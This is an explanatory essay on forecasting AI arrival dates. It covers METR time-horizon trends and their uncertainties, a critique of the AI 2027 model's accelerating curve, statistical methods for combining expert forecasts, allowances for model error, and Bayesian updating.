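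The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Most of the times for the longest tasks are guesses. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

If these errors make every system's horizon too long by a factor of two, which is one doubling, the arrival date moves by only four to seven months at the usual estimates of the doubling time. An error confined to the newest systems affects the date more, because it also changes the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a little less than a year before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about one hour. Growth from one hour to 11 hours 59 minutes over that period means a doubling every 3.2 months, while growth to 7 hours 11 minutes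 means one every 4.0 months.

Results from other tasks also suggest that researchers know the growth rate of AI time horizons better than their current length. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure, but finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. At that rate, the two estimates are about eight months of progress apart. *BRIDGE* (2026), which combines several benchmarks, finds a doubling time of about six months.

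### Where the trend begins

The growth rate depends on which systems the forecaster includes. In January 2026 METR reported that the time horizon of AI systems had doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The same table listed Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one month of human work, or 167 working hours, would take about five more doublings. That is 32 months at the rate since 2019, 21 months at the rate since 2023 and 15 months at the rate since 2024.

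Choosing a start year means deciding whether progress changed pace. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, fitted a trend line that could change slope once, and found that it did so in early 2024, with ability rising more than seven times as fast afterwards. When he combined this line with a straight one, the line with the bend got 64% of the weight. He called this a lean rather than a clear win, since the two fitted almost equally well.

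Part of the bend may come from measuring difficulty by human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are similarly hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

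Leading systems crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour in February 2025. That could explain some of the fast growth since 2024, but not all of it, because growth stayed fast above that stretch. METR's figures rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. This rate is based on only two systems, though, and METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

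### Four trends through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted on LessWrong in February 2026, compares four curves for how the average ability of AI systems changes with release date. Its model gives each system its own ability. It also gives each task its own difficulty, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

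If ability rises linearly, horizons double at a constant rate. If it rises quadratically, each doubling takes less time than the last. A power law can speed up or slow down, though the fitted version speeds up. The saturating curve levels off. All four fit the past about equally well, with a Brier score of about 0.067, but they give different dates for a 50% horizon of one month or of 125 years. The AI Futures Project has used the longer horizon for its automated coder.

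| Trend in ability | One month, average date | 125 years, average date | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The linear and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. A forecaster who fits only the linear trend will report a 95% interval 28 months wide, and the average dates from both accelerating trends fall before it begins. Her interval accounts for uncertainty in the parameters but not in the choice of curve.

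METR's data count against some trend shapes. The fitted power law did not support steadily slowing growth. Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating one would probably fit the whole period best. Adding the older systems showed a bend that none of the four trends fits well, but it did not distinguish between them.

The reanalysis also included a trend that becomes infinite on some date. The estimate of that date stayed close to the model's initial assumption, so the data provided almost no information about it.

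The 80% horizon is also disputed. According to the reanalysis, METR's 80% figures are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because a random task of a given length is often much harder than a typical one. For Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gives around 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the random task is the right standard, but his Bayesian model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the reanalysis treats errors in guessed human times as real differences in difficulty. He and Kwa also pointed out that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition than to the typical-task one.

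The shape of the trend affects the date even more than this large disagreement does. Under the linear trend, switching from typical to random tasks delays the date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. Switching from the linear to the quadratic trend, still using random tasks, brings the date forward by 44 months, to December 2030.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve directly to METR's horizons and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height when growth begins to slow. On the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, METR estimated horizons of about 1.5 to 2.3 hours for leading systems around that date, which suggests a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. Even at 7 hours 11 minutes, Opus 4.6 is above that ceiling, so this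 particular curve has failed.

Ge and colleagues' broader argument still stands. They think training larger models drove the early growth and teaching models to reason step by step drove the later growth. If each source of progress follows its own S-curve and their effects multiply, the total can look exponential as long as new sources keep appearing. METR's data can't show whether another will appear, and Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone can't rule out continued exponential growth.

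### Why more measurements may not settle it

A few more systems may not show which trend is right. Suppose AI starts from a 12-hour horizon. On one trend, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which is the reanalysis's estimate for the linear case. On the other, the first doubling also takes 4.3 months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time from start | Constant doubling | Shrinking doubling | Ratio |
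|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 83 hours | 103 hours | 1.2 |
| Two years | 575 hours | about 2,600 hours | 4.5 |

After a year, the trends differ by about a quarter, much less than the factor of two in METR's usual error bars. After two years the difference is large enough to see, but to measure it METR would need tasks that take people hundreds or thousands of hours, and none of its current tasks takes more than 30.

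Adding longer tasks would help, but it can also change the estimated trend. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

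Testing more systems on the same tasks doesn't remove errors in the estimates of how long those tasks take people, either. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Other kinds of data may be more useful. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs of the same task can show how the risk of failure changes during the task, which horizon curves can't. This matters for very long tasks because a system that becomes less likely to fail once it is under way will do better on them than one whose risk stays constant. Researchers could test the idea that AI will speed up its own development by measuring how much faster AI companies now work, which a pass rate on coding tasks doesn't show.

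### Where to put the finish line

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the two main forecasters behind the first *AI 2027* timelines model, disagreed widely about what time horizon their coding milestone required. Jurkovic thought an 80% horizon of 1.5 working months would be enough, while Lifland wanted 10 working years, partly to allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real work.

The longest 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. At 167 hours a month, Jurkovic's target is about 250 hours, which is 6.3 doublings away, and Lifland's is about 20,000 hours, which is 12.7 doublings away.

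| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 2.1 years (June 2028) | 3.7 years (January 2030) |
| 10 working years | 4.2 years (July 2030) | 7.4 years (September 2033) |

In this table, changing the target from Jurkovic's to Lifland's doubles the wait, and changing the growth rate increases it by three-quarters. METR's data provide at least some evidence about the growth rate but almost none about the target.

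Part of the difficulty is that nobody has precisely defined a very long horizon. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but most human projects that last for months involve other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do the whole project alone. He thinks there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve repeated contact with a person.

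The forecast date also depends on the kind of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four to seven months and both skills improve at the same rate, AI would reach a given horizon in screen-based work two to four years after reaching it in software. A forecaster whose milestone includes ordinary office work can't use the software trend without adjusting for this lag.

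Some jobs also need more than 80% reliability. Kwa thinks some tasks aren't worth handing to AI until it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, more than METR has in total. The trend could accurately predict when AI reaches 80% success and still give too early a date for work in which mistakes are expensive or hard to notice.

### A curve that reaches infinity

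The first *AI 2027* model, published in April 2025, shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It gave about 40–45% of its weight to a curve on which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. It gave roughly the same weight to a constant doubling time.

A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym worked through the mathematics and the code. On the shrinking curve, the time taken by the first n doublings is

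4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total stays below 45 months however large n is. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target, because neither appears in the formula.

| | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
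| 15 minutes to 1.5 working months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 working years | 234 months | 45 months |

If the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's target comes more than two years after Jurkovic's. If it shrinks, the gap is about eight months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times less than the real figure, also delays Lifland's target by only eight months. The forecast therefore depends very little on the measurement of what AI can do, since it would be nearly the same for an AI that can do almost nothing.

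The date depends on 4.5 months divided by the 10% reduction, which puts the infinite horizon at 45 months. A reduction of 5% would put it at 90 months, and one of 15% would put it at 30. The model let the 4.5 months vary between runs but fixed the reduction at 10%. The caption of a graph on the *AI 2027* website gave the reduction as 15%, but the model did not produce that graph.

The model then sped up every curve to allow for AI helping with research, so even its "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially. As a check, the physicist ran this part backwards and found it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

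Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second version of the model, which began with the date when AI would reach the best human score on RE-Bench. They fitted a curve to RE-Bench results, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves.

The physicist also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both had three adjustable numbers and matched the points almost perfectly, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

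### Was the model worth publishing?

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes, promised to correct the graph and explain the model more clearly, and dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. They did not accept that the criticism refuted their main conclusion, that AI could plausibly reach the coding milestone by 2027. An updated version already had medians of 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a 25–40% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027.

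They defended acceleration by arguing that extending the time horizon from 100 years to 1,000 probably requires fewer new skills than extending it from one day to ten. Kwa also thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case growth must eventually become faster than exponential. This is a decent reason to include some accelerating curves, but it gives little guidance on when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and a 10% reduction beginning at 15 minutes was close to a guess. Lifland agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, and thought the case for acceleration was much stronger at long horizons than at short ones.

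Lifland argued that the model was worth publishing because it was the least bad one available, showed readers where the dates in *AI 2027* had come from, and gave other people something to criticise and improve. He didn't think anyone could forecast AGI by extending measured trends alone, so he preferred to estimate the missing quantities openly. When a reader complained that the technical details seemed tuned to match the forecasters' intuitions, Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent. He agreed that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

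The defence is largely right about publishing the model. An outsider found the 45-month limit because the forecasters had released their method and code, and nobody could have found a similar mistake in a date based on private judgement. The defence is less convincing about how much weight the model deserved. If forecasters choose the inputs partly because the results look plausible, agreement between the model and their intuitions is weak evidence for either. Yet Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in significant part because of this model.

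The group replaced it in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which put the coding milestone three to five years later. The change came more from better modelling than from new evidence about AI. Even a three-year shift is longer than the 28-month interval that the reanalysis gets from a linear trend. The group later found that its August 2026 model had expected too little acceleration, so the new date wasn't necessarily more accurate.

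## How should competing models and experts be combined, and how wide should the result be?

Forecasters who fit different curves to the same data get dates years apart, and the data often don't show whose curve is right. Relying on a single model or expert therefore ignores a good deal of known disagreement. The alternative is to combine several distributions into one. Of the three common ways to do this, one can give an 80% interval more than twice as wide as another for the same two forecasts.

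### Three ways to average two forecasts

Suppose an early forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2036. A late forecaster gives the same three probabilities for 2036, 2048 and 2060. We can fill in the other years using *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 90% chance is odds of 9, and a 10% chance is odds of 1/9. If the early forecaster's odds multiply by 9 every four years and the late forecaster's every twelve, the curves match all six probabilities.

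A *weighted mixture*, also called a linear pool, averages the probabilities at each date:

F(t) = w × F₁(t) + (1 − w) × F₂(t).

F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the probabilities the two forecasters give for arrival by date t, and w is the weight on the first forecaster. With equal weights, the combined probability of arrival by 2036 is the average of 90% and 10%, which is 50%.

*Averaging percentiles* means taking the mean of the two forecasts' dates at each probability. The two 10% dates, 2028 and 2036, average to 2032. The medians average to 2040 and the 90% dates to 2048.

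*Averaging log odds* takes the logarithm of each forecaster's odds at each date, averages the logarithms and converts the result back into a probability. For two equally weighted forecasts, the combined odds are the square root of the product of the two odds. By 2036 the two odds are 9 and 1/9, so the combined odds are 1, a probability of 50%. By 2048 they are 6,561 and 1, so the combined odds are 81, a probability of about 99%.

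| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance of arrival after 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 | 0.02% |
| Late forecaster | 2036 | 2048 | 2060 | 50% |
| Mixture | 2029 | 2036 | 2056 | 25% |
| Averaged percentiles | 2032 | 2040 | 2048 | 10% |
| Averaged log odds | 2030 | 2036 | 2042 | 1.2% |

Only the mixture shows how much the forecasters disagree. Averaging percentiles gives a 16-year interval because the original intervals are 8 and 24 years wide, and it would still be 16 years wide if the late forecaster shifted all her dates by a century. The averaged forecast has a median of 2040. The early forecaster thinks arrival by then is 99% likely, while the late forecaster thinks it is 19% likely.

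A mixture's variance is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus a term for the disagreement between their mean dates. In this example, disagreement accounts for 54% of the total. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends this result to a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score.

Averaging log odds gives the most influence to whoever is closest to certain. The early forecaster thinks there is only a 1 in 6,562 chance of arrival after 2048, which brings the combined probability close to zero despite the late forecaster's 50%. If she gave it no chance, the combined probability would be zero too, whatever anyone else thought.

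Averaging percentiles also has a practical problem with AI timelines. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will never arrive has no 90th-percentile date to average, but a mixture can still include her forecast.

### Which average scores best

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) raised a strong theoretical objection to mixtures in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. They showed that mixing tends to increase the spread, and that a mixture of calibrated forecasts is too wide. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) repeats the warning for forecasts of when an event will happen, which have the same form as an AI timeline.

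To see why, suppose AI's arrival date depends on the supply of chips and the pace of algorithmic progress, and each independently adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of four years. One forecaster knows everything about chips and the other knows everything about algorithms, so each is uncertain only about the other's subject and correctly reports a standard deviation of four years. The midpoint between their dates is a better guess than either, with a typical error of 2.8 years. But the mixture's standard deviation is about 4.9 years, because it adds their disagreement to each forecaster's own uncertainty. Averaging their percentiles gives a standard deviation of four years, which is still too wide.

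This agrees with Krüger's more general result that averaging percentiles can be better calibrated than mixing without fully solving the problem. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites two comparisons that favour averaging percentiles overall. In one, averaging percentiles also did better than mixing or logarithmic pooling (a close relative of averaging log odds) when the individual forecasts had large biases.

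Krüger shows that under the Brier score and related scores, a mixture beats the average score of its members by exactly the amount of their disagreement, whatever happens. The early forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2036, and the late forecaster gives it 10%. One will score 0.01 and the other 0.81, an average of 0.41, while the mixture's 50% will score 0.25 (lower is better). Averaging percentiles instead gives a 25% chance, which will score 0.06 if AI hasn't arrived by then but 0.56 if it has, worse than the two forecasters' average.

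Despite the guarantee, the mixture may not beat the better forecaster, and it may not be calibrated. But the proof that mixtures are too wide assumes that the original forecasts are calibrated. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so some of the extra width may correct for that.

The chips example also assumes that the forecasters know different things. If two people have read the same papers and still disagree, they may have nothing to teach each other, and one of them may have the wrong model. Their midpoint is then not an especially good guess. A mixture suits this case better, so it seems the best default for competing models of AI progress. Averaging log odds or percentiles makes more sense when each expert has made a complete judgement from partly different evidence.

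### Epoch's weighted review

When Epoch AI reviewed AI timelines in January 2023, it combined models as a mixture and judgement-based forecasts by averaging their log odds. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each one's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. They also weighted five judgement-based forecasts by how well calibrated they expected each to be. These included the AI Impacts survey and a forecast by Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record.

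| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Rate of major AI discoveries | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Scanning and simulating a brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
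| Models combined | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgement forecasts combined | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

The combined 8% for 2030 is higher than the roughly 6% weighted average of the five figures above it. Epoch averaged smooth curves it had fitted to the forecasts, and those curves don't always match the original numbers.

The choice of weights greatly affects the combined result. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. Applied to the table's figures for 2050, the first person's weights give about 41% and the second person's give 16%.

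Epoch warns that the result depends even more on how the forecasts are combined. Averaging percentiles would put the models' combined median after 2101 instead of in 2089. The model based on past discoveries would account for much of that delay, although its weight is only 3%. Its median is after 3000, so it would push the average at least 28 years later than if its median matched Cotra's.

These dates aren't usable now, because the review is nearly four years old and the forecasts were for somewhat different milestones. Its two totals also weren't independent. Cotra's personal forecast, one of the five judgement forecasts, came from an updated version of her model, and Holden Karnofsky's drew on several of the models in the table.

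Epoch's reason for using a mixture is still sound. If each model follows from its own assumptions, the total chance of AI is the sum of the probabilities the models give, each multiplied by the chance that the model's assumptions are right. But Epoch's weights add up to 1, which leaves no probability for all five models being wrong.

### Allowing for the model being wrong

A forecaster can leave room for this even if she uses only one model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how, using the safety assessments for the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance is

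P(event) = P(event given sound model) × P(sound) + P(event given unsound model) × P(unsound).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and his colleagues thought the correction would make little difference to moderate probabilities, because they were considering arguments that are seldom flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and they treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. The rate for AI timeline models is surely much higher, so the correction matters even for a forecast of 70%.

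They suggest splitting the chance that an argument is sound into the chance that its background theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculations are right. A forecaster who put these at 90%, 80% and 97% would have about 70% confidence in the argument. The first *AI 2027* timelines model had faults of the last two kinds. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the earlier model didn't properly account for diminishing returns to software research, and its code had a bug in its estimate of how much AI would speed up that research.

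The August 2026 model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If a forecaster thinks the model is 70% likely to be sound, and would give the event a 35% chance if it isn't, her overall estimate is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 35% = 59.5%.

This is very close to the 60% that Brendan Halstead chose when he cut the same model's output by hand. The calculation is only an illustration, because Halstead didn't say he used this formula. He mentioned several specific worries, such as that AI's unreliable judgement might limit its usefulness, as well as unknown problems that he thought should make the median later.

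The formula does show the minimum doubt implied by Halstead's cut from 70% to 60% for an automated coder by 2030. Even if an unsound model meant no chance of one by then, he would need to think the model at least 14% likely to be unsound. His other cut, from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, fits the same 70% confidence in the model if the chance given an unsound model is about 57%.

Eli Lifland made a different kind of adjustment in December 2025. With his own inputs, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His 10th percentile was mid-2027. With the previous model, he had moved his median for a slightly more demanding milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and he thought the later date looked better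 in hindsight. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but put more probability on both early and late dates. He gave a 9% chance that AI progress would become extreme by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

Kokotajlo's approach makes more sense for errors whose direction nobody knows. Lifland's experience with one earlier model is weak evidence that mistakes usually make forecasts too early. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In November the group decided that its August model had included too little acceleration. The formula allows for errors in either direction, raising a probability when the model's figure is below the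 forecaster's fallback estimate and lowering it when the figure is above. If the model gave a 1% chance of arrival within a year and the fallback was 5%, the formula would give 2.2%.

### A check that uses no trend

The hardest number to choose is the chance of AI if the model is unsound. Tom Davidson's *semi-informative priors* are one place to start, because they don't rely on comparisons with the brain, or on time horizons or any other trend in what AI can do. According to Epoch, the method treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far, and estimates how likely the next ones are to succeed.

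The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1 in (n + 2) chance. But it also gives the first attempt a 50% chance, which is absurd for building human-level AI. Davidson therefore considered a family of similar rules. In one simple version, the first attempt has a chance of 1/m. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts is

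k / (m + n + k − 1).

Davidson focused on the chance of AI by 2036, given that it hadn't arrived by 2020. If each calendar year since 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and there would be 16 more attempts by 2036. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 16/179, or about 9%. A first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%, and Laplace's rule, which sets it at 1 in 2, gives 20%.

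The definition of an attempt also matters. If an attempt is a fixed amount of research instead of a calendar year, rapid growth in research means many more attempts soon. Suppose there were 64 attempts by 2020 and there will be another 64 by 2036. If the first attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of success, the chance of success by 2036 is 28%, compared with 9% when each calendar year counts as an attempt.

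Epoch's summary of Davidson's results puts the probability of transformative AI at 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Using 6% as the fallback in the earlier calculation would cut the 70% forecast to about 51%. That is probably too low, because an automated coder is a less demanding milestone than transformative AI and Davidson's method ignores what current AI systems can do. A forecaster can reject a compute model and still have plenty of evidence that AI has become good at programming. Davidson's figures are more useful as a floor and for showing how much of a forecast comes from evidence of recent progress.

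### Does disagreement require a broad range?

In a Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues for a broad distribution without using a formula. He says that informed people have all responded to the evidence and still disagree, so a narrow range is reasonable only for someone who thinks the others very seldom see things more clearly than she does. Between equals, each should see more clearly than the other about half the time. Many of these people also come from different fields, and no individual is well placed to judge all of their evidence. Ord suggests that a reasonable option is to mix the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, who were all predicting when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

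Some experts may deserve more weight than others, but unequal weights narrow a mixture less than one might expect. If the early forecaster in the first example gets 80% of the weight, the mixture's 90% date is still 2048, twelve years later than her own. The late forecaster's weight has to fall to about 5% before the range ends within a year or so of the early forecaster's.

Giving somebody a weight that low would also be hard to justify. Meteorologists usually estimate weights from past forecasts and their outcomes, but nobody has such a record for the arrival of human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views on the risks of the coming century. Weights based on reputation may be little better than weights based on agreement with one's own view.

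Ten experts who all rely on METR's time horizons don't provide ten independent opinions, so a cluster of similar dates should get less weight than its size suggests. But sharing a source doesn't justify a narrower range. If people disagree after seeing the same data, they probably disagree about how to interpret it, and a mixture suits that kind of disagreement.

Herding can make a group look more certain than it should be. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift minus one doubles every five months. This was longer than the survey data suggested, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Deferring to people you respect is often sensible, but anyone who then combines his forecast with theirs counts their opinions twice. Ord notes that Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later since 2023 and Erdil's has moved earlier. Both may have learned from events or from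 each other, and the two possibilities would justify different amounts of confidence.

Some forecasts differ because they are for different milestones. Combining a forecast for automated coding with one for a doubling of the rate of scientific progress gives a wide range even if both forecasters expect the same future. Anyone combining them should first convert both to the same milestone or leave one out.

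Ord's argument works well against forecasters whose 80% intervals are only a few years wide, unless they can explain why the people who disagree with them are wrong. It is less helpful for choosing between an interval of 25 years and one of 100, because a mixture's late end depends heavily on the included forecaster with the longest timelines, and the fact that informed people disagree doesn't settle who counts as informed.

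### When three methods agree

Agreement between methods could be a reason to become more confident. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated how much effective compute an automated coder would need using three "anchors", based on time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. It combined them in a weighted mixture, with the most weight on uplift. All three gave similar dates.

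The agreement struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head. It made his own forecast slightly more confident than the model's. The group called the agreement somewhat encouraging but said they were still very uncertain.

The three anchors are less independent than they look, because they all rely on the same model for the projected growth of computing power, the number of researchers and the effect of AI on research. An error in any of these is likely to move all three dates in the same direction. The data also overlap. The uplift estimate relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, the revenue estimate drew on Anthropic's revenue, and METR's time horizons come mostly from the kind of technical tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

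The forecasters also chose the inputs themselves. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they used 5 to 7x as their median because they expected growth to slow. That may be right, but making such judgements let them arrive at a date that seemed plausible. They acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the results of the simpler uplift model before he set his uplift figures.

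Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a second argument reduces the chance of error if it is independent of the first. If three anchors each have a 30% chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose the parts they share have a 20% chance of being flawed and, if those parts are sound, each anchor has an independent 12.5% chance of a flaw of its own. Each anchor still has a 30% chance of being unsound, but the chance that all three are is just over 20%.

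The agreement still makes it less likely that the date depends on a mistake peculiar to one anchor, such as choosing the wrong time horizon for an automated coder. But it is little evidence for how wide the range should be. A mixture of three identical distributions is as wide as each of them, so Kokotajlo's extra confidence was an adjustment by hand, as was Halstead's extra doubt. Both men had started from versions of the same model.

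Halstead was right to distrust the model, though he now seems to have moved his dates in the wrong direction. The group decided in November that the model was wrong. They could not have learned this from the agreement between anchors, because those anchors shared the model.

Kokotajlo's fourth method was to compare actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. He estimated that progress was about 75% as fast as in the scenario, where an automated coder arrives about 1.75 years after the starting date. At that pace, it would take 1.75 / 0.75, or about 2.3 years, and arrive in mid-2027. At 60% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo saw this as further agreement, but he had helped to write the scenario, and one measure in the comparison was the group's own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI software research.

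### When a range is too wide

A forecast range can be too wide, although most of the evidence on human judgement is about ranges that are too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan describe the goal as a forecast that is as *sharp* as possible, meaning concentrated on particular outcomes, while remaining calibrated. An unnecessarily wide range fails by that standard, which is also why the interval score penalises width.

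Epoch's combined models gave an 80% interval from 2032 to 3022. The late end came from extending the fitted curves of models with very long tails. Probabilities add up to 100%, so putting more on the distant future left less for nearer dates, even though such a wide range may look humble. The models' median was 2089, while the judgement forecasts had a median of 2045.

Mixing can have the same effect on a smaller scale. In the first example, the early forecaster gave AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2036, but the chance in the equal mixture was 50%. If she was right, someone who planned around the mixture would have prepared too little for those years.

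A forecaster can also allow for the same error more than once. Halstead had already cut 70% to 60% because the model might be wrong. If a reader applied the same formula to the 60%, with 70% confidence in the model and a 35% fallback, she would get 52.5%. If she then mixed his forecast with those of several slower experts, and widened the whole range because people tend to be overconfident, she could end up with much more uncertainty than any single reason supports. Kokotajlo and Ord also publish forecasts that include their own doubts, so treating these as raw model outputs would count those doubts twice.

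Statisticians can correct a mixture that is too wide by adjusting the spread of the individual distributions before mixing them, or by reshaping the mixture afterwards. Both methods need past forecasts with known outcomes to set the size of the correction. For AI timelines, the closest substitute is a set of shorter-term forecasts, such as predictions of benchmark scores within the next year. If outcomes keep falling near the middle of a group's combined ranges, those ranges are probably too wide. The recent record on AI benchmarks doesn't fit that pattern, since forecasters had given low probabilities to several of the outcomes.

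A formula alone therefore can't determine how wide a long-range forecast should be. A forecaster should include forecasts from the models and experts she can't confidently dismiss, convert them to the same milestone, and leave some probability for all of them being wrong. She should widen the result further only if she can name an error that the earlier steps haven't covered.

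## How far should new evidence move an estimate?

A forecaster who has settled on a range will soon have reasons to change it. Companies release stronger models, researchers publish new measurements, and months go by without the milestone arriving. Bayes' rule gives the right size for each change. For arrival by some fixed date,

odds after the news = odds before × (chance of the news if AI arrives by then) / (chance of the news if it doesn't).

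The fraction is called the *likelihood ratio*. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave top-expert-dominating AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's charts. The group's November range for the same event was 35–65%. Moving from 23% to 50%, the middle of that range, raises the odds from 0.30 to 1. To justify that change, the news in between had to be about 3.3 times as likely if such AI is coming before 2028 as if it isn't. The ratio would be 1.8 for a move to 35% and 6.2 for a move to 65%.

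News that is equally likely whether or not a hypothesis is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate, however exciting it is. A reader asked Lifland and colleagues whether OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model had influenced the August forecast. One of them said no, because their forecasting model already allows for more powerful systems every few months.

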